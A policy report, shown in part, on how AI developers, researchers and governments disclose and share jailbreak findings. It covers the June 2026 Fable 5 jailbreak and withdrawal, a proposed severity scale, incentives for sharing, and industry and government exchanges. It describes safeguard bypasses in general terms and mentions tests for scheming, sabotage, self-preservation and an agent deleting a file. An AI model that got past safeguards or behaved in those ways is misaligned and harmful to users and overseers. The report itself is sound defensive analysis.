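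Google's objection is more fundamental. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that when Google launched the bounty in October 2025, it said it cared deeply about jailbreaks but did not think a reward programme was the right format for problems with content. It regards fixing them as long-term work and prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products. One advantage of reports made inside a product is that they can automatically include the conversation and the model version.

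Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had nowhere to describe the jailbreak method that had produced it. This is a serious gap, because a company that sees one bad answer may not realize that the same method would produce many others. The need for long-term work is no reason to refuse a detailed report, since the people doing that work would presumably want to read it.

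Google may exclude fewer prompt attacks from its AI bug bounty program than news coverage suggested. Longpre and colleagues consulted Google's form in January 2026 and found that the company accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent only content violations elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists both prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope.

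An email address doesn't guarantee an answer either. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to one, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Someone may have read the report, but a reporter who hears nothing more can't know whether to wait, write again or warn someone else.

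Confidentiality terms can change quickly when enough people object. Anthropic at first required the companies testing its Mythos model to keep confidential any software flaws they found with it. Critics said this left smaller organisations exposed, and Anthropic then let testers share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. An AI had found those flaws in ordinary software, but the same argument for telling everyone at risk applies to flaws in AI systems.

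### Which flaws need an embargo

Some flaws don't need a period of secrecy. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that would give malicious actors meaningful help in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible fix. This category includes universal jailbreaks and a few other severe safeguard failures. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer while the developer works on a fix. If the flaw may transfer to other developers' systems, Transluce may also tell those developers.

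Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing a behavioural flaw, such as flattery, deception or bad responses to users in mental distress. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, publishing the flaw helps attackers very little and lets people choose a safer product, while an embargo would mainly protect the company's sales.

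Advance notice normally requires a feasible fix. If Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, many of them have no specific fix and don't qualify. A developer that calls a problem unfixable in the short term therefore weakens its own case for an embargo. Transluce avoids the worst result with an exception for information that would do more harm than good, such as details that help produce dangerous weapons, especially if nobody can patch the model.

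The policy also allows Transluce to withhold some of its attack prompts, which helps detect partial fixes. If a developer receives 40 of 50 prompts and its update blocks all 40, testing the other ten will show whether the update fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start by narrowing their NDAs. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models have the flaw. This would be a small concession for the companies and would remove the clearest obstacle to warning others.

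One medium-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify the identity of people who submit them, grade the findings by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

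CERT/CC already does some of this, and expanding it might be quicker than creating a new body. It would need a biologist with suitable clearance to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen are correct. It would also need money to pay researchers, since someone who could earn $50,000 from OpenAI for a finding has little financial reason to give it to CERT/CC for free. If the developers provided that money, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it grades.

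It is harder to deal with a developer that doesn't respond. CERT/CC can threaten to publish after 45 days because publication usually helps users protect themselves, for instance by turning off the faulty software. A clearinghouse can't responsibly threaten to publish a working biology jailbreak, and the developer knows it. The clearinghouse could instead publish the company's name, the date it was notified and the fact that the flaw remains open, while keeping the method secret. To do that fairly, it would have to retest the models itself, because the 2025 note shows that vendors' statements may reveal little about whether they have fixed anything.

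## Judging how serious a reported jailbreak is

In mid-2026 there was no common standard that a clearinghouse could use to grade jailbreaks. The word "jailbreak" covers both a trick that makes a chatbot swear and one that gets it to help attack a power grid. A developer with twenty new reports has to decide which to fix first, which justify an urgent call to a competitor, and whether any is bad enough to withdraw the model. Senders and recipients who measure seriousness differently will disagree about these decisions. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even these developers, who listen to FAR.AI's findings, dispute how severe the problems are and set their own timetable for fixes.

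In June 2026 a disagreement of this kind took one of the most capable AI models off the market for more than two weeks.

### How a report took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic considers this model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to defensive work by a few trusted organisations. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

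Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

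On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 pm they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they did not describe. A formal order followed at 5:21 pm. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before.

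Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber says in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

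### What the two sides were judging

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then it had tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

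Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous capabilities. They called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which does not show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

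Amazon has not publicly explained how serious its researchers thought the finding was. Anthropic showed the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the model had done the kind of work that defenders need from it.

Others besides Amazon's researchers also got past the safeguards. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, a jailbreak bounty programme, found that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. It had counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was evidently harder to break than its predecessors, though testing stopped early when the model went offline.

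Anthropic was judging what the model had given the researchers, which was little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, while government officials appear to have been judging what the model could do if someone got past the rest of its safeguards. A minor bypass is only weak evidence that anyone can get past the others. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published any of its own.

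The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order either. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which foreign organisations could use Mythos, a problem that no severity score would have resolved.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

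In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
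|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
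| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The raters add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, they can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

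Adding scores is reasonable when each level of the scale is several times as serious as the last, because adding points then has the same effect as multiplying the underlying factors. For example, a technique that makes each attacker ten times as dangerous and reaches ten times as many attackers does roughly a hundred times the damage. Capability gain needs its special rule because a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability does no extra damage, however many of them have it.

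*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the severity scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces the kind of database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

### One jailbreak, scored in 2021 and today

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell to show how timing changes a rating. Log4Shell is a real vulnerability, discovered in December 2021, in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. NIST gave it 10 out of 10 on the usual scale for software flaws, according to Beraud (2024), in *Log4Shell*.

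If the jailbreak happens in December 2021, capability gain is high, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell at that point. Breadth depends on what else the technique can do, and is zero if it finds only Log4Shell. The raters judge ease of weaponisation by how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique would need. Discoverability is zero if a trusted researcher has kept the technique secret, and gets the full score if someone has posted it online.

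If the technique were narrow and secret, only capability gain and ease of weaponisation would add to the total, so the provisional level might seem too low for a flaw as bad as Log4Shell. The raters could then raise it, since one of the reasons the draft gives for raising a level is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, which Log4Shell was in 2021.

Suppose the same jailbreak happened today. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing. Log4Shell itself keeps its score of 10 because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021.

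A CJS rating therefore needs a date. The rating can also rise, for instance when someone leaks a secret technique. It must specify the model too, which matters when companies share findings. A technique that works on two companies' models may enable expert-level attacks with the stronger model but nothing new with the weaker one, so each recipient has to score capability gain for itself.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new and would be rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic had made the same argument to the government in June, and it wrote the scale right after the dispute. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is a poor reason to withdraw a model. But the rating depends heavily on what the jailbreak is compared with.

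Other companies' poorly protected models make that choice harder. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking four frontier models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If raters count a jailbroken rival as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards will lower the ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. The lower ratings may accurately reflect what attackers can do, but they would let the least careful developer set the standard.

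### What happened to the software score

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* divides the measurements into four groups. The base group covers what stays constant about a flaw, the threat group covers what changes over time, and the environmental group covers what is particular to one user's systems. The supplemental group holds further information. If nobody fills in the threat and environmental groups, the score uses worst-case values for both.

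Many organisations have used the base score alone to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision framework that takes such circumstances into account. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

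The CJS scale avoids part of this trouble, because capability gain and discoverability both change with events. But none of its axes covers where the model is running. As Resilient Cyber points out, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot poses a very different risk from the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. The developer often can't know which its customers have built, so customers would have to assess that part themselves. Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, just as most didn't when using CVSS.

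### Who decides the score

Anthropic's draft explains how to score a jailbreak but doesn't specify who scores it or how to settle disputes. A developer benefits from a low score, while a researcher who wants a reward or publicity benefits from a high one. The ban on lowering a provisional level does little to help, since a developer can set a low provisional level from the start.

The developer should probably still score first, because it has the logs and can test the technique immediately. An outsider could then check every high score, every disputed one and a random sample of the rest. Several people could also score the same twenty jailbreaks separately and publish how often they agree. If their scores often differ by two levels, the scale won't be much use for resolving disputes.

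The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests that the scale be run by an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security and is already developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author has an interest in this suggestion as a founding member of that scoring project, but the objection to companies running the scale that rates their own products is fair.

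CNAS makes four recommendations that would give the government more of the work. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also set up a permanent process for receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak, trying it on other companies' models and authorising publication. They would judge each jailbreak's severity on four axes, and the government would match its response to the result. The response could range from a patch, to broader safeguard repairs and user identity checks, to ending public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

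Three of CNAS's axes resemble Anthropic's: "universality" (breadth), "unlocks" (how dangerous the output is) and "diffusion" (how many people can get or reproduce the technique). The fourth, "depth", has no counterpart in the CJS scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. One that lasts through a whole task can do more damage.

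Trying each jailbreak on many companies' models is the most valuable part of the plan, because the results would show whether the attacker gains anything new and which developers to warn. The NSA's role is harder to defend. If the *Washington Post* is right about the NSA's lobbying in June, the agency had taken a side before anyone reported the jailbreak. CNAS also doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be before the government cuts off a model, which was the main question in June.

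Anthropic is only slightly more specific. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cripple banks or power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

The idea of a common scale has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. The industry body's backing makes competitors more likely to use the same words for the same danger, but the complaint about companies grading themselves still applies.

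### Biology, and failures without an attacker

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and parts of it would work badly for biology. Anthropic could check its claim about Amazon's finding by running the same tasks on other models. Nobody can safely test directly whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, so raters would have to rely on experts' opinions or harmless substitute experiments. The breadth score could also mislead raters, because a technique that works for only one pathogen would score low even though one pathogen may be enough for a catastrophe.

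0DIN has a score that covers chemical and biological threats. According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), it measures how much prohibited content a model produces and combines the results into a number from 0 to 10. The amount of prohibited content is easier to measure than capability gain, but a long answer copied from a textbook could score high without helping anyone.

Failures that involve no attacker need a different scale. When an agent deletes a colleague's file to free up space, there is no technique to discover or use in an attack. Raters would need to know how often the failure happens, how much damage it does and how likely people are to notice in time. Reliability engineers have long rated failures in roughly this way.

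*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would model the levels on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and publish them within six months. But the levels would rate whole models, so a developer with a new jailbreak report would still need another way to decide how urgent it is.

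## Exchange between competing developers

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had a reason to help that most competitors lack. The fourth premise in the case for sharing, that people who hold findings have reason to pass them on, looks weakest between companies that sell similar models to the same customers.

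Specialists would like more exchange. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks better sharing of information and incidents second among AI security priorities for importance, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### Why a company would tell its rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each found a flaw that probably affects the other's model. Each finding is worth 5 to the company that receives it. Sharing costs the sharer 2, which covers staff time, legal risk and whatever the finding gives away about its own work. A's payoffs are:

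| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3 | −2 |
| A withholds | 5 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by withholding, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can do better. Suppose A and B each find something new every quarter, and either will stop sharing for good if the other withholds once. A company that keeps sharing gets 3 every quarter, while one that withholds gets 5 once and then nothing. Let δ be the weight a company gives to a payoff next quarter, compared with the same payoff now. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if

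3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.4.

More generally, δ has to be at least what a company loses by sharing divided by the value of what it gets back. A threshold of 0.4 is easy to meet, since few healthy companies would swap a dollar next quarter for 40 cents today. But δ is also lower when a company doubts that the exchange will last. A company that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within months has little use for what they would share later.

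*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the pace of AI development. In its model, two firms can hold back now because each knows that if it races, the other will race later. Withholding a finding is harder to detect than speeding up, which eventually shows in a firm's products, because a firm that withholds looks the same as one that found nothing. If the other firm notices a withheld finding with probability m, the threshold for sharing becomes δ ≥ 2 / (2 + 3m). When m is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.77, even if no one ever wrongly accuses an honest firm.

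The game also assumes that the two findings are equally valuable, but the maker of the most robust model may gain little from attacks found on weaker ones. If B's findings are worth only 1 to A, A loses 1 whenever both share, so the exchange isn't worthwhile for A, however patient it is.

A might still share to prevent an accident at B. If A loses 2 by sharing but avoids a loss of 3 from such an accident, A is better off at once, whatever B does. The 3 can be an expected loss, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 from an accident.

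In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and exchange lessons, because the public and regulators were likely to hold one company's accident against all of them. But a rival's accident can also benefit a company. When California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and soon had one fewer competitor.

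The motive is also weaker when the harm is hard to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety if harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If B's chatbot slowly worsens some users' delusions, there may never be a scandal that hurts A, whereas people would be much more likely to notice if someone used B's model in a cyberattack on a hospital.

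### Free-riding and the wish to look safer

In a larger group, each finding helps more companies, while the company that shares it loses about the same amount. With six members and the same numbers, a company that shares gains 5 from each of the other five and loses 2, for a total of 23. A member that contributes nothing gets 25. The threat of expulsion should easily deter it, since it would lose everything the others send. But members have to notice the free-riding first, and be willing to expel a large company that may say it had nothing to report.

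Economists studied this problem in computer security long before it arose in AI. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that firms that share security information can reach the same level of security for less money. Without further incentives, though, each firm tries to rely on the others' spending, and the industry invests too little. They concluded that an exchange must reward members for contributing.

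Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in 2005. In their model, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the firms' products are closer substitutes. This is encouraging for AI, where customers can switch between similar products fairly easily. The two economic models differ partly because Gal-Or and Ghose let security affect how firms compete for customers. Neither deals with flaws as unpredictable as a language model's, so they show what incentives are possible but not how large those incentives are for AI developers.

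A company that advertises safe models has a good reason to find and fix its own flaws, and may gain a reputation for candour by publishing them. But it gives up part of its advantage if it helps a rival become equally safe. If that raises what it loses by sharing from 2 to 4, the threshold for δ doubles to 0.8.

A warning can also show rivals how far a company's work has advanced. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a competitor that sees a warning and decides whether to speed up its own work. Its example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, which combined a warning with benchmark results. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In the model, when a confidential channel is added, advanced developers send some of their warnings privately, and each public warning then causes much less acceleration. Acceleration is harder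 to prevent in a private exchange among rivals, because those who receive the warnings are the ones most able to speed up.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main exchange now working between frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum helped members' researchers brief each other on findings such as jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

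The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe who is behind an attack and how they got in.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

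The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, emphasizing large-scale dangers, so a chatbot that flatters its users probably falls outside it. This scope fits developers' incentives, since a catastrophe at one developer is the kind of accident most likely to hurt its competitors too.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, making model development safer, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding and fixing a company's own vulnerabilities. The list explicitly allows members to generate synthetic data and fine-tune a model on it to close known safety gaps. A member could therefore turn a jailbreak shared by another member into training examples, as rapid response requires.

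These limits should make sharing less risky for the company that discloses a failure. Suppose OpenAI tells Google that a change in training made a model much better at attacking computer networks. The limits allow Google to write a test for the same ability, but not to use the information to make its own models better at such attacks. A breach would be hard to prove, because Google's engineers can't forget what they have read and might have had the same idea anyway. The Forum's public accounts mention legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but don't describe audits or penalties for misuse.

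In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology or cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

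Outsiders can't easily judge these claims because the Forum hasn't published how many findings members sent, whether all six contributed, how quickly recipients acted or which flaws they fixed. They can't tell whether the agreement has solved the free-rider problem or whether one company shares most of the findings. Publishing totals and typical response times would help a good deal without revealing anything about a particular jailbreak.

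FAR.AI's jailbreak tests give outsiders a little evidence of the exchange's effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026, more than a year after all three companies had signed the agreement. Either the exchange had not given Google the findings it needed, or Google had not made full use of them.

In February the Forum announced plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to open more channels to governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are useful outside the group but too sensitive to publish.

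In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described a more commercial use of the Forum. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone breaks a developer's terms of service by using its model's answers to train a competing model. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate here, because a copier blocked by one developer can move to the next, and reporting a copier doesn't embarrass the company that does it.

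The Forum also treats copying as a safety problem. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is a fair point, but the episode is weak evidence that members are equally open about failures in their own models.

### Testing each other's models

In a more direct exchange in summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run, and both published their results on 27 August.

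OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models:

| Area | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Following the right instructions when a developer's and a user's conflict | Claude did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 and clearly better than the other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more errors |
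| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving users to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

Anthropic tested for helping with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

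The comparisons are rough. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models and replayed them on Claude. This probably made Claude look better than it was, since it may have had other weaknesses that nobody was looking for. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

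VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded that models trained to reason step by step resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI's results mostly support this, but in one jailbreak scenario Claude did better with its reasoning switched off. A developer that receives such a finding should therefore test it on its own model before relying on it.

OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. OpenAI thus learned little new about its weaknesses, although some of Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, tested things that OpenAI's tests didn't. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 earlier that month, and it was already replacing the models tested, so the same tests would have been more useful before release.

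As a way of sharing, though, the arrangement avoids two problems in the game. Each company could see whether the other had done its part, and because both published together, neither could take the other's results and withhold its own. It worked even though, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August over an alleged breach of its terms. But such tests take a lot of staff time. In eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, Anthropic says it expects closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of its safety testing.

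### The American plan for an AI-ISAC

Other industries often use an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. American industries began setting these up in the late 1990s, and sectors such as finance, water and healthcare now have them. A member that detects an attack sends a report to the center. Analysts check it, compare it with other reports, remove the victim's name if necessary and send a warning to the other members. Many ISACs use colour labels to show how widely recipients may share the information, from red (named individuals only) to clear (anyone).

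The center makes sharing easier because a bank can warn its competitors without telling them it was the victim, and the center's analysts can see who contributes. Hiding the victim's identity is harder in AI, because only a few companies make frontier models and a jailbreak prompt may reveal which model it was written for.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, had already published a playbook in January 2025 that was meant to help companies and government agencies voluntarily share information about AI security (CISA, 2025).

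Progress since then has been slow. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that he knew of no completion date. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen says that officials did not want to duplicate groups that companies already run. He also wanted to avoid a design so unsatisfactory that the industry would later set up a parallel group.

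On 4 October President Trump announced a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was still missing a month later, and that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. The AI-ISAC had apparently not opened by early December.

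Lack of trust may be as big an obstacle as administration. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left companies and the government with little trust in each other. She still wants a permanent channel between them, because companies can't see classified information about who is trying to misuse their models. The gap is widest in biology, where she finds no established way for government and industry to share such information.

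Even a working AI-ISAC might cover only some AI failures. Its stated purpose is to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. These threats include vulnerabilities in AI models and criminals' use of AI to write phishing emails. A failure that involves no attacker, such as an agent deleting a colleague's file, may not qualify.

### When AI finds the flaw in someone else's software

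Two exchanges that began in 2026 are easy to confuse with these efforts. In both, AI finds flaws in ordinary software, and the people who make or run that software need the warning.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive work. It loosened the programme's confidentiality terms in May, and partners may now share their cyber findings with regulators, other companies in their industry, the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and the public, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

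The change matters most to organisations outside the programme. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, but smaller banks may run some of the same software. Under the old terms, JPMorganChase could have found a serious flaw and been unable to warn them formally. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress who had pressed Anthropic for the change, also asked OpenAI to adopt it for its programme for vetted security researchers.

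The White House set up a similar exchange in July. Its coordination group brings together AI developers, including makers of open models, and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities and avoid duplicate work. It fulfils an executive order from June, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

| Channel | Where the flaw is | Who takes part | State in early December 2026 |
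|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Frontier AI models | Six developers | Running since March 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | AI systems; also attacks that use AI | Not settled; AI companies, infrastructure operators and government are likely | Apparently not open |
| Project Glasswing | Ordinary software | Anthropic and selected partners, who may warn others | Launched in April 2026 |
| White House group | Ordinary software | AI developers and essential services | Set up in July 2026 |

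Software flaws are easier to share than model failures because the recipient can often install a finished repair. Mozilla, for example, used a single release to fix all 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser. Success at this kind of exchange is therefore weak evidence of whether developers will tell each other about their own models' failures, or whether the recipients could do much about those failures.

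### Who should be in the circle

The Forum argues that sharing soon loses its value if members fear legal trouble or competitive harm. A small, closed exchange has clear advantages, because people are likely to be more candid with a few counterparts they know and small groups leak less information.

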